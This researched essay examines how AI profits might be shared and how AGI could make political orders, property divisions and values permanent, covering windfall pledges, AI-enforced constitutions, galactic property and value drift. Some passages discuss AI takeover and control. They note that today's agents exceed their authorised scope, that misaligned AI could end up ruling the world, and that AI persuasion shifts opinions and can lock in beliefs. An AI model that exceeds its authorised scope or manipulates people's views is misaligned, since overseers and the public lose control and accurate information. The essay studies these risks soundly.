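A company might sign because the promise costs little while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning windfall profits, and put the expected cost at $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Their figures give nearer $1 billion when discounted at the 10 per cent rate they use, but the point still holds. American courts usually judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it, so shareholders would struggle to have the promise overturned later. Facebook's 2005 grant of stock options to Mark Zuckerberg was similarly reasonable at the time, though the options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion.

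This reasoning works only before a company expects a windfall. After that, it would be giving up real money by agreeing to share, and its shareholders would have a better case against it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be preferable overall, but a clause needs the consent of individual companies rather than a political majority, and the money can cross borders. They also worry about accounting tricks. A company with half the world's income might be very hard to sue, and they admit that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its word.

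*Democratising AI* (2023) offers another reason to share AI profits. Generative AI draws its value partly from centuries of human writing and art, so payments could be compensation for that work. People may defend the money more firmly if they see it as owed to them than if they see it as a gift.

### What have the AI companies promised?

OpenAI began with a stronger commitment than the Windfall Clause. As Alexander describes it, investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and all further profit would go to a nonprofit. If they had invested $10 billion and the company had paid out $100 trillion, they would have received $1 trillion and the nonprofit $99 trillion.

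OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rose steeply. Without those extra shares, it would get $26 trillion of a $100 trillion payout. If the company is only moderately successful, the foundation does better than it would have under the cap. It would get $130 billion of a $500 billion payout, all of which would previously have gone to investors. So the change costs the public most if AI takes over the economy. Even then, 26 per cent would be far more than the small-share argument needs, although new share issues shrink the percentage unless the foundation takes part in them. The money would support people who had lost their wages only if the foundation spent it on them. Alexander suspected that the restructured nonprofit would fund ordinary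 good causes, such as hospitals, instead of a universal income.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, far more than the 10 per cent in Alexander's joke about moons. The pledge covers only the founders' own shares, not those of other investors. If founders held a tenth of a company, such a pledge would cover 8 per cent of it. That could again be plenty if the founders keep their word, but the Giving Pledge is a reason not to assume that they all will.

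### Does it matter who has more?

Alexander thinks that if the owners do share, and everyone has a good home, excellent medical care and as much leisure as they like, being richer would bring most people little except pride. A neighbour with "a 20% bigger moon" might annoy them, but wealth is only one kind of status. Malala Yousafzai and Dolly Parton are admired for things other than their wealth, and people could still compete to be funny, kind or good at chess. Living far from the rich would also help if people mostly compare themselves with those around them.

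Some evidence suggests that people care about their position for its own sake. When Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health in the 1990s, about half said they would accept half the real income to have more than others. They cared much less about having longer holidays than others. Answers to a hypothetical question don't show how anyone would feel after decades of plenty, but they suggest that abundance would satisfy some wants much better than others.

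L Rudolf L's main objection is about influence rather than envy. People without money have often changed the world by starting a company, making a discovery or leading a movement. If machines did all of these better, and only people with capital could buy them, someone born without capital might live comfortably but could affect little beyond their own friends and neighbours. Alexander might reply that most people have never had much influence on the world and live happily anyway. For them, a guaranteed income could be much better than a bad job.

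A person's health and comfort depend mainly on how much they have, but their control over shared resources also depends on how much others have. If one family owned 99.9 per cent of everything and wanted to cover the Moon with monuments to itself, people living very well on the remaining 0.1 per cent could not outbid it.

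## Could AI make a political order or a division of property last indefinitely?

A family that owned 99.9 per cent of everything could outbid everyone else only while it kept its property, and nobody has yet found a way to guarantee that. Governments haven't found a way to guarantee their own survival either. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could change this. They think that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution and let it defend itself, it could keep pursuing its founders' goals, almost whatever they were, for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue that this would be feasible, but leave open whether anyone would do it.

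Foreign enemies, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and revolts have all brought down past states. To survive them, an institution would have to preserve its founders' goal, pursue it faithfully and stop everyone else from interfering.

### Preserving the goal

A ruler's wishes rarely outlive the ruler for long. Writing them down helps, but leaves open any question the ruler never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about embryo editing. With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind as well as a text. It might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent years asking the founders about difficult cases. Later officials could start up this mind, describe a dispute and get a ruling.

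Digital storage could keep the mind exactly as it was. Suppose each bit in a copy has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted each century, independently of the other copies. With five copies, the chance that at least three have a particular bit wrong is about 1 in 100,000. A mind might take a quadrillion bits, but with 25 copies, the chance that the majority is wrong about any of them is below 1 in 10,000 per century. If the institution restores every copy to the majority version each century, damage doesn't build up. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less storage, and similar methods can protect a computation while it runs.

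One earthquake could destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would store copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could then destroy them all. This part of the argument is hard to fault because it relies on mathematics that engineers already use.

### Carrying it out

Human officials and soldiers have goals of their own, which is why rulers fear coups. AI systems might be more dependable if their designers could give them exactly the intended goal. Researchers call this the alignment problem and have not solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution trying to make itself permanent would face an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, so it wouldn't need to control systems much smarter than their designers. Without rivals, it could also run slow and expensive checks. And its founders might accept an AI successor that shared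 most of their values, because a long line of human successors would change something in every generation.

The values of a well-aligned AI system could still drift as it learned about the world. Suppose a constitution promises every citizen an equal dividend, and a court in 2400 must decide whether people born on Mars are citizens. An AI judge with three centuries of experience would know a lot about Mars, but its values might have changed. The court could instead start fifteen fresh copies of the original judge, explain the facts of the dispute to each in a different order, and follow the majority. If each copy had an independent 10 per cent chance of misreading the founders' intentions, the majority would be wrong in about one in 30,000 cases.

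But the copies are identical, so their mistakes may not be independent. If a clever argument misled the original judge every time, all fifteen copies would reach the same wrong answer. For errors like this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that less-informed copies should question better-informed ones and inspect their reasoning directly, if researchers learn how to read it. Where the copies still disagree, the institution could choose a safe, second-best answer and keep its systems away from the argument that caused the trouble. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy, or halt all technological and social change so that no new questions arose.

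Those measures might well work, but few founders would want to accept their drawbacks. The fresh judges also have to learn about the dispute from somebody. They could help decide how to brief one another, but the first would have to rely on an account written by a system that might already have drifted.

### Invasion, succession, invention and revolt

A world government would have no foreign enemies on Earth, and its citizens could not compare it unfavorably with other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were so obviously richer and happier. No world government has ever existed, but that is weak evidence about the future, because one has been technologically possible for only a short time.

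Caplan also thinks that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Stalin had a programme to make himself immortal, and Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he would still be ruling Russia if it had worked, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. His statistical analysis of political leaders indicates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years, because most dictators fall to rivals long before old age stops them.

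Sandberg based his estimate on dictators who needed human generals. A ruler who never aged but had an 8 per cent chance each year of losing power in a coup, a revolt or an invasion would last 12.5 years on average. If loyal machines cut that risk to 0.1 per cent, the average would be a thousand years. Ending ageing could therefore matter much more once AI had removed the other dangers. In democracies, elections would still limit how long leaders stayed in power. Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He credits democratic institutions with the regular turnover.

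New technology has often changed which values prosper. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. It might end sooner if one institution controlled as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, because a powerless group would need an extraordinary invention to overtake it.

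A revolt usually succeeds when soldiers or officials join it or stand aside, and AI systems loyal to the institution would do neither. They could also watch the population. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, so an AI guard watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Guards for everyone would have cost about six times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen at least sixfold per decade, and if it fell at that rate for four more decades, a guard would cost under $70 a year.

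Finnveden and colleagues doubt that an institution would need to go that far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are least sure about hacking, since a highly centralised world could have weaknesses that a divided one lacks. They worry less about natural disasters. Large asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions threaten civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines with nuclear power could keep running until the sky cleared.

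They regard the arguments about storage and disruption as solid and the argument about faithful execution as somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long while standing still. A trillion years would require space travel and might bring encounters with aliens or unknown physics. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they think the case is robust enough to justify at least a 20 per cent chance. These figures are their own judgements, and whether the founders would commit the resources that stability requires is a separate uncertainty.

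### Rulers and heirs who never change their minds

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes three ways individuals could extend their influence. The first is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies might not cooperate, though. As Finnveden and colleagues note, each would pursue its own happiness, and copies of Stalin seem quite likely to plot against one another.

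Rulers could also design their successors. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents might eventually do the same for children. A dictator would not need to watch citizens designed never to want to rebel. The same technology could stop moral change in a free society, if every generation made the next one share its views. A rich family could design heirs who would never question the founder's trust deed.

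Finally, people could modify themselves. A religious believer might choose a faith that no evidence could shake and a desire to keep it. An owner who feared he might one day give away his fortune could remove the desire to do so. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the long-run future will be, mostly through routes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI.

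### Lock-in escape velocity

A government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and then another forty. He calls this process, by which a short hold on power becomes indefinite, "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders could also entrench more over time, starting with their own positions and later adding particular laws.

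Finnveden and colleagues argue that leaders might start building a lasting order without intending it to last indefinitely. If AI compresses centuries of upheaval into a few years, leaders may have to make institutions very stable just for them to last the leaders' own lifetimes. Much of the work is the same however long an institution lasts, so extending its life from decades to millennia might then take little extra effort.

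Whether a regime lasts for ever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk in period *k* is *r*ₖ, the probability that it never loses power is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{\infty} (1 - r_k)$$

The table compares three regimes that all start with a 10 per cent risk.

| Risk in each period | Still in power after 10 periods | After 100 periods | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
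| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% (10% divided by the period's number) | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% (halves each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

When the risk halves each period, the risks add up to only 20 per cent, and a regime that survives the first few periods is almost safe. In the middle row the risks add up without limit, so every such regime eventually falls, although about 24 per cent would survive a million periods.

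In MacAskill's example, the periods get longer, but he doesn't specify how the risk changes. If the first term is ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and every term carries a 10 per cent risk, the regime will eventually fall, but it has a better than even chance of lasting 630 years. If every term were ten years, it would have the same chance of lasting 60 years.

A tiny risk that never goes away would also rule out permanence. A regime with a 0.1 per cent risk of ending each century has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need to keep the risk to about 1 in 14,000 per century. Sources of drift that nobody can exclude therefore matter a great deal to claims about millions of years, even if they hardly affect a claim about the next three centuries.

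The risk might also rise. MacAskill's *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) restates the idea. Jacob Watts, commenting on it, observes that the story about entrenched rulers assumes their motives won't change. Rulers who had been secure for a century could quarrel or lose interest in ruling, unless they had already used the technologies that stop people from changing.

### Great estates or equal dividends

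An AI-enforced constitution could combine these pieces. In MacAskill's sketch, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then makes every police and military machine obey the constitution and refer disputes to that AGI. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in many places and restarts the original from time to time to check that the working versions haven't drifted.

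The machinery could enforce very different divisions of property equally well. One constitution might bar any government from taxing the founding families' trusts and require the trustees to reinvest 90 per cent of the returns. Another might give every citizen an equal, unsellable share in the income of a national fund. In either case, if a later parliament voted to change the arrangement, no official or police robot would carry out its decision.

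Permanent rules don't necessarily produce a permanent division, though. Under a constitution that only protected property and free exchange, families could keep overtaking one another in wealth indefinitely. Even a guaranteed dividend could become small relative to private wealth. Suppose the national fund starts with half of a country's capital and pays out all its income, while private owners reinvest enough to grow their capital by 10 per cent a year. After fifty years, private fortunes would be 117 times as large and the fund would own less than 1 per cent of the total. To keep the division fixed, the constitution would have to guarantee citizens a set fraction of all capital or income, and the AGI would need the power to collect it from the richest owners.

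Such a constitution could last without a world government. One country could enforce it at home, and it would last if the country later became dominant or could reliably defend itself. Two countries could also bind themselves by treaty, provided each could verify that the other's military AI obeyed the treaty.

### Why settling space could fix the first division

On Earth, a family without land can still get rich from a new industry. But if industry's growth eventually depended on energy and materials from space, whoever controlled the stars would control most of what there was to own, and nobody could make more stars. Space settlement could also begin soon after AI began speeding up research. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each spacecraft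 could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

Whether the first settlers could keep what they had claimed depends on whether space is "defence-dominant", meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a hypothetical war between neighbouring galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, in which both sides have already invented everything useful.

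The attackers might be able to combine the energy of all the stars in a galaxy into a laser that could blow up the Earth in about a thousandth of a second, and the target would get no warning. But the attackers would see the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could still hit a star or a planet, because its path is predictable, but they would have almost no chance of hitting a habitat that keeps changing course at random.

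A projectile could steer towards the habitat, but even at 90 per cent of the speed of light it could give the defenders about a quarter of a million years' warning, and a gentle push from a laser would make it miss. Invaders who wanted to capture territory would also have to stop on arrival. Millidge, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), points out that they would have to carry the fuel to brake. If stopping one tonne of ship took nine tonnes of fuel, they would have to accelerate ten tonnes for every tonne that arrived. The exhaust would also show the defenders exactly where to aim.

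Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it. This conclusion assumes that the defenders are well prepared and have left their planets for billions of moving habitats. A young colony around a single star would be much easier to destroy, and people who liked living on planets might never become so hard to hit. Attackers may have the advantage close to Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, mobility and tracking already give them one there. A first division of space would therefore be most vulnerable in its early years, while most of the owners and their property were still near the Sun.

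### Who would get the stars?

In a hypothetical world of 100 people and 10,000 star systems, one person owns half the wealth, nine others own 40 per cent between them, and the remaining ninety share 10 per cent. This is roughly how wealth is divided among American households now. Under a first-come rule, the richest person might own the first fleet and claim 9,000 systems, leaving the rest to the next nine people. In an auction, everyone might bid the same fraction of their wealth. A third rule gives everybody 100 systems and lets them sell. In the table, each of the ninety then sells 80 systems, and the ten richest buy them in proportion to their wealth. The last rule also gives everybody 100 systems but bans sales.

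| Rule | Richest person | Each of the next nine | Each of the other ninety |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 9,000 | 111 | 0 |
| Auction | 5,000 | 444 | 11 |
| Equal shares, sales allowed | 4,100 | 456 | 20 |
| Equal shares, no sales | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The result of a first-come rule depends more on timing than on wealth, so a small country that launched a probe early could beat a rich one that waited. Catching up would be very hard, because a probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would need about 110,000 years to overtake one that had left a thousand years earlier at 99 per cent. The rule also rewards people who burn resources to go faster, so it would suit what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake. He worries that such values could outcompete better ones even after researchers have solved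 alignment.

An auction favours whoever is rich when it is held, but it also raises money. If the auctioneer divided the proceeds equally, each of the ninety would get back nine times what they had paid and still own 11 systems. They would be better off immediately, though a single payment might be small compared with what the other 9,000 systems produced over the following billion years.

The LessWrong post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026) criticises a rule in the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* that lets people trade claims to space for assets on Earth. In that scenario, the distribution of wealth before AGI ends up reflected in permanent ownership of galaxies. The post compares this to Russia after communism, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. It argues that far more than luxury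 is at stake, because the owner of a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as the owner of one, and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long.

The post suggests banning sales, as many countries ban the sale of organs. This would protect people from selling too cheaply, but it would also stop someone from swapping eighty distant stars for a house by the sea. The post also suggests allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell for a later competition or civic process. That would leave almost everything unallocated for now, because well under a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars are that close. *AI 2040* suggests a slower version, with 10 per cent of resources allocated at once, another 10 per cent after a century and another after a millennium. Both plans need someone to stop settlers from leaving early.

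Current law doesn't provide for any of these rules. The Outer Space Treaty says that no nation may appropriate any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights* notes that almost everyone reads the ban as covering individuals too, though some people have argued that individuals could still stake claims. A summary of the treaty by UNOOSA, the United Nations' space office, says states are responsible for what private organisations do in space.

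Lawyers disagree about whether someone may own material taken from an asteroid or a planet. If a settler may own everything extracted from a star system, it hardly matters that nobody may own the system itself. Wiblin's well-prepared defenders, for example, would take their stars apart for hydrogen. Even a clear ban would only hold while governments respected it, and any state can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

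### Enforcing the rules far away

If a colony broke the rules, its neighbours might take millions of years to find out and respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe should carry a superintelligent AI to enforce property rights and a few universal prohibitions wherever the probe settled. This "nightwatchman" would keep military control of the colony and let no ship leave without a copy of itself. The inhabitants could otherwise govern themselves, and the nightwatchman's values would stay fixed even if theirs drifted.

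The proposal is meant to address the risk that comes with having so many colonies. If each star system had a one-in-a-billion chance of turning dangerous, a galaxy with 400 billion stars would have about 400 dangerous ones. They would be hard to stop from outside because defence would have the advantage over attack.

But the nightwatchmen could fail too. If every colony uses the same design and it has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, there is a 1 per cent chance that all the nightwatchmen fail together. Using ten independent designs would make that practically impossible, but it would raise the chance that at least one was flawed to nearly 10 per cent. Ten designs could be worse than one if a single colony could build a weapon that destroyed everything around it, which physicists can't yet rule out.

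### Would the enforcer stay the same?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would produce stable values. In his blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last for centuries while their values change greatly. Software doesn't age either, he adds, yet it changes constantly and "consistently rots". He also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that learning never changed.

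Hanson's examples show that long-lived things drift when nobody is determined to stop them. An old program stops working mostly because the systems around it change, while an archived copy stays identical. An institution that kept the original judge, the hardware to run it and several independent checks would be trying much harder to prevent drift than any city or software firm has. His point still applies to the judge's usefulness, because the more the world had changed since the founders' time, the more the judge would have to learn before it could rule on anything, and the more opportunities it would have to drift.

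Hanson also doubts that one power would take over the world. Commenting on the paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, Hanson (2012) argued that total control over future values would require either all the teams building AI to agree or the first successful team to stop the others. AI with a transparent design would also have to be among the earliest and most efficient kinds. In his review of MacAskill, he adds that aliens would compete with any Earth-based order in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues expect the first encounter with aliens to be billions of years away, so the division of property could still last long enough to seem permanent.

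Rivalry between powers is a more immediate obstacle. Only an institution with no serious competitors can use the most reliable defences against drift, such as halting research or checking every decision many times, without falling behind. If one power froze its technology while a rival of equal size grew by 5 per cent a year, the rival would be over 130 times as large after a century. A government would therefore have to become dominant before it could safely stop changing, and until then competition would push it to adopt new AI systems before it fully understood them. An enforceable treaty could remove that pressure, but both sides would need to be able to inspect each other's AI.

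The technology to make any of this work doesn't exist yet. AI developers in 2026 cannot reliably keep their agents within their authorised scope, even on tasks lasting hours or days. *A nightwatchman on every probe* concedes that perfect reliability is "not achievable today", though its authors hope that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may eventually provide it. They say they would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcer would keep to its narrow code.

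*AGI and Lock-in* is concerned with what developers could achieve with decades of work and no competitors, and today's failures are weak evidence about that. Those failures are much stronger evidence against an early attempt. A government that replaced its police and army with agents as unreliable as today's would face a far greater risk of failure than 0.1 per cent a century, and if it failed, power might not return to the people. Finnveden and colleagues think that if developers deploy AGI widely without solving alignment, the most likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI systems. They leave open whether those systems could keep their goals stable.

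## Could values drift away from sharing?

Until somebody can build a reliable AI enforcer, a national dividend will last only as long as voters support it. That support could fade without any coup or crash. Suppose everyone supports the dividend at first, 95 per cent of supporters' children also support it, and all opponents' children oppose it. After twenty generations, or about 600 years, support would fall to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

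| Supporters' children who also support it | Support after 3 generations | Support after 20 generations | First generation without a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 12% | 7th |
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 14th |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 69th |

If repealing the dividend took a two-thirds majority, opponents in the middle row would have enough votes in the 22nd generation instead of the 14th. The table also assumes that no opponents' children become supporters. If 15 per cent of them did in each generation, support in the middle row would level off at 75 per cent, and opponents would never have enough votes for repeal.

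### What could change people's minds

A generation that lost its wages would remember why it voted for a dividend, but its great-grandchildren might not. Experiences in youth seem to affect political views for decades. *Growing up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014) used American survey answers from 1972 to 2010 to compare people whose regions had been through recessions at different times. Those who had lived through one when young were more likely to think that success depends on luck rather than effort, to support redistribution and to vote for left-wing parties. The NBER's summary of the paper adds that they had less confidence in public institutions, so hard times may make people more supportive of sharing but less trusting of the governments that would have to organise it.

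If full automation ended recessions, later generations would never live through one. But they might still support sharing if, as Trammell and Patel suggest, voters see income from capital as less deserved than pay. Growing up amid great inequality could make people used to it or more aware of its harms. Changed circumstances will probably shift attitudes, but it is hard to say in which direction.

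Owners who disliked the dividend could also pay to change people's minds. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, cites several experiments on AI persuasion. Writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. Short conversations with an AI system weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. It may be easier to argue someone out of a falsehood than out of supporting a dividend that pays their rent. The dividend's defenders could use the same tools, so a lot depends on who controls the systems that most people talk to.

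The last possibility is that somebody designs the next generation. MacAskill's dictators and dynasties would do so deliberately, but a school system could have a milder effect by accident. If most children learned from AI tutors made by three or four companies, a small change in training could alter what a whole generation thought was fair. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, point out that developers can already train AI to share the values of a techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist or a devout traditionalist. They would instead hold every system to a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which doesn't include support for sharing. A tutor that met this standard would explain the dividend truthfully, but its pupils could still decide to abolish it.

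Attitudes could also shift with no change of mind at all, if families that opposed sharing had more children.

### East and West Germany

German reunification is a rare chance to measure how fast support for sharing changes when people's political and economic system changes. The Allies drew the border in 1945 for reasons unrelated to Germans' views on welfare, and average incomes on the two sides had been almost identical before the war. The East then spent 45 years under a communist government that redistributed heavily. In October 1990 it adopted the West's political and economic system.

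In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used household survey data from 1997 and 2002 on who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the elderly and people needing care. In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to choose the state than West Germans with similar incomes, education and occupations, so the East's relative poverty doesn't explain the gap.

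Over the next five years, East Germans' support for the state fell by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. At that pace the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. About a third of the convergence came from younger people replacing older people who died, and the rest came from people changing their minds. The twenty-generation calculation assumes that views change only between parents and children, so it may understate how fast support can change.

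Living under communism for longer seems to have made people favour the state more. Among Germans born in 1930 or earlier, those from the East were 21 to 49 percentage points more likely than those from the West to favour the state. Among those born after 1975, the gap was 3 to 11 points. About 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, so those who stayed may have already favoured the state more. But that alone wouldn't explain why their views changed after 1990.

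The forecast of 20 to 40 years assumed steady convergence. Fuchs-Schündeln and Bondar, in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), find that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed significantly. Germans born after 1990 also appear to have taken on some of their parents' views. Such slowing can make a gap last much longer. A 15-point gap that shrank by 4.5 points every five years would close within 17 years. If it shrank by 30 per cent every five years instead, 3.6 points would remain after 20 years.

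East Germans went on supporting state provision after the collapse of the state that had taught them to expect it, so a dividend that ran for decades might build enough support to survive one or two hostile governments. A longer interruption would be more dangerous, because people might get used to living without the dividend.

The German evidence can't show whether support could disappear entirely. East Germans were moving towards the views of people in another generous welfare state, and West Germans' support for state provision was steady or rising. Everyone in the survey also lived in an economy that depended on people's work.

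### Attitudes that lasted six centuries

Some attitudes have changed far more slowly. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared German towns that had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348–50 with towns that had not. The towns with medieval attacks tended to have more violence against Jews in the 1920s, more votes for the Nazi Party and more deportations after 1933. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

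That is compatible with the German survey, because Voigtländer and Voth show that differences between towns persisted, and such differences can persist even when the average changes a lot. For example, support for a dividend might be 80 per cent in one town and 60 per cent in another. If it fell by 35 points in both, to 45 and 25 per cent, support would still be higher in the first town, but both would vote to abolish the dividend. Local traditions of sharing could therefore survive for centuries without protecting a national policy. Hatred of a minority may also pass from parent to child more easily than willingness to pay for strangers does.

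### Drift and moral progress

Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In his 2018 essay *On Value Drift*, he argues that the values of human societies have drifted throughout history, roughly as in a random walk, with no obvious limit to how far they can go. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so values would typically drift ten times as far in a hundred generations as in one. On this view, people should expect their distant descendants not to share their values, with or without AI.

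*Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) argues that cultural drift has become more dangerous. The world once had many small cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures, and peace and wealth let even badly adapted ones survive. Circumstances also change faster, so a culture can go further wrong before anything corrects it.

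Hanson's point about variety applies to sharing. If a hundred countries ran their own dividends and half gave them up, they could still copy the half that kept them. If the world had a single culture, one change of fashion could end all the dividends. But stronger competition between cultures wouldn't necessarily help, because it might favour countries that spent little on their people, as L Rudolf L fears.

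The usual reply to worries about drift is that much past drift has been moral progress. Most people in 1750 accepted slavery and would have thought a public pension for every old person absurd. If they had been able to fix their values permanently, today's support for sharing would not exist. A sceptic can answer that every generation judges the past by its own standards, so past changes in values always look like progress.

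A better test is whether people would still endorse a change if they knew how it came about. If citizens argue for ten years about whether their dividend should also go to foreigners, and decide that it should, that is hard to call drift. But if they lose interest in the poor because their AI assistants rarely mention poor people, nobody has chosen the change on reflection. Most real cases are mixed. Abolitionists won arguments, for example, but economic and political conditions also affected who listened.

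### Assistants that remember who people were

AI could speed up drift in values by changing people's circumstances quickly and giving everyone a persuasive companion. It could also slow drift, because an assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour and may then reinforce them.

Tomašev and colleagues model this second possibility. At each step, the assistant's picture of a person's values moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. The person moves a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, and a fraction *w* towards whatever values suit the times. If the times change at a constant speed, the person ends up trailing behind them by

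$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\ \text{steps}$$

If *w* is 0.05, a person with no assistant is 20 steps behind. With an assistant and the paper's standard settings of 0.1 for both α and λ, the lag doubles to 40 steps. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag to 120, but raising λ to 0.5 as well brings it back to 40, because the assistant then detects changes in its user sooner.

The paper also simulates 1,000 people who each have an assistant, influence their friends, and hold a position on each of sixty values. When the values that suited the times suddenly changed a lot, people whose assistants had a weak pull on them soon adjusted. Those whose assistants had a strong pull did not, and they kept using their assistants heavily because the assistants still agreed with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

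Institutions that follow public opinion make the effect larger. If they respond to opinion as fast as people learn from circumstances, the paper's equations imply that, even without assistants, society changes at half the speed outside pressures would otherwise produce. With assistants, it changes at a third of that speed under the standard settings and a seventh when α is 0.5.

A country that already shared its wealth might welcome the delay. In the model, people are better off when their values fit their circumstances, so if circumstances came to reward hoarding, the same lag would protect the dividend. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish harmful change from helpful change, and that a strong attachment to old values may sometimes be a safeguard. They propose that assistants weaken their pull and learn faster when a person's values no longer fit. An assistant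 could do this only if it could tell which values fit, and people often disagree about that.

The model's main result follows largely from its assumption that assistants pull people towards their past selves. Nobody has measured how strong that pull is in real life. The simulated population has no births or deaths, so the model applies at most to changes within one generation.

### Hearing one's own opinion back

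*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a feedback loop that links people through the chatbots they use. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she suspects the dividend makes people lazy. The company trains its next model on conversations like hers, and she reads in the new model's answers that many people think the same. She takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects her own opinion, and she expresses the view more confidently in her next conversation.

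In their mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate some quantity, and the people never talk to one another. The AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as their own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and equal weights, the threshold is 0.1. Everyone eventually finds the truth at 0.09, but at 0.11 echoed beliefs outweigh new evidence and the group grows ever more confident of something false. Real people may give a chatbot less weight when it speaks for millions, and some check facts elsewhere, so the condition is harder to meet than it looks.

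Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a hundred agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents discussed four questions from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four, the group ended up near one extreme of opinion. If voters behaved the same way, a country evenly split over its dividend could become almost unanimous for or against it.

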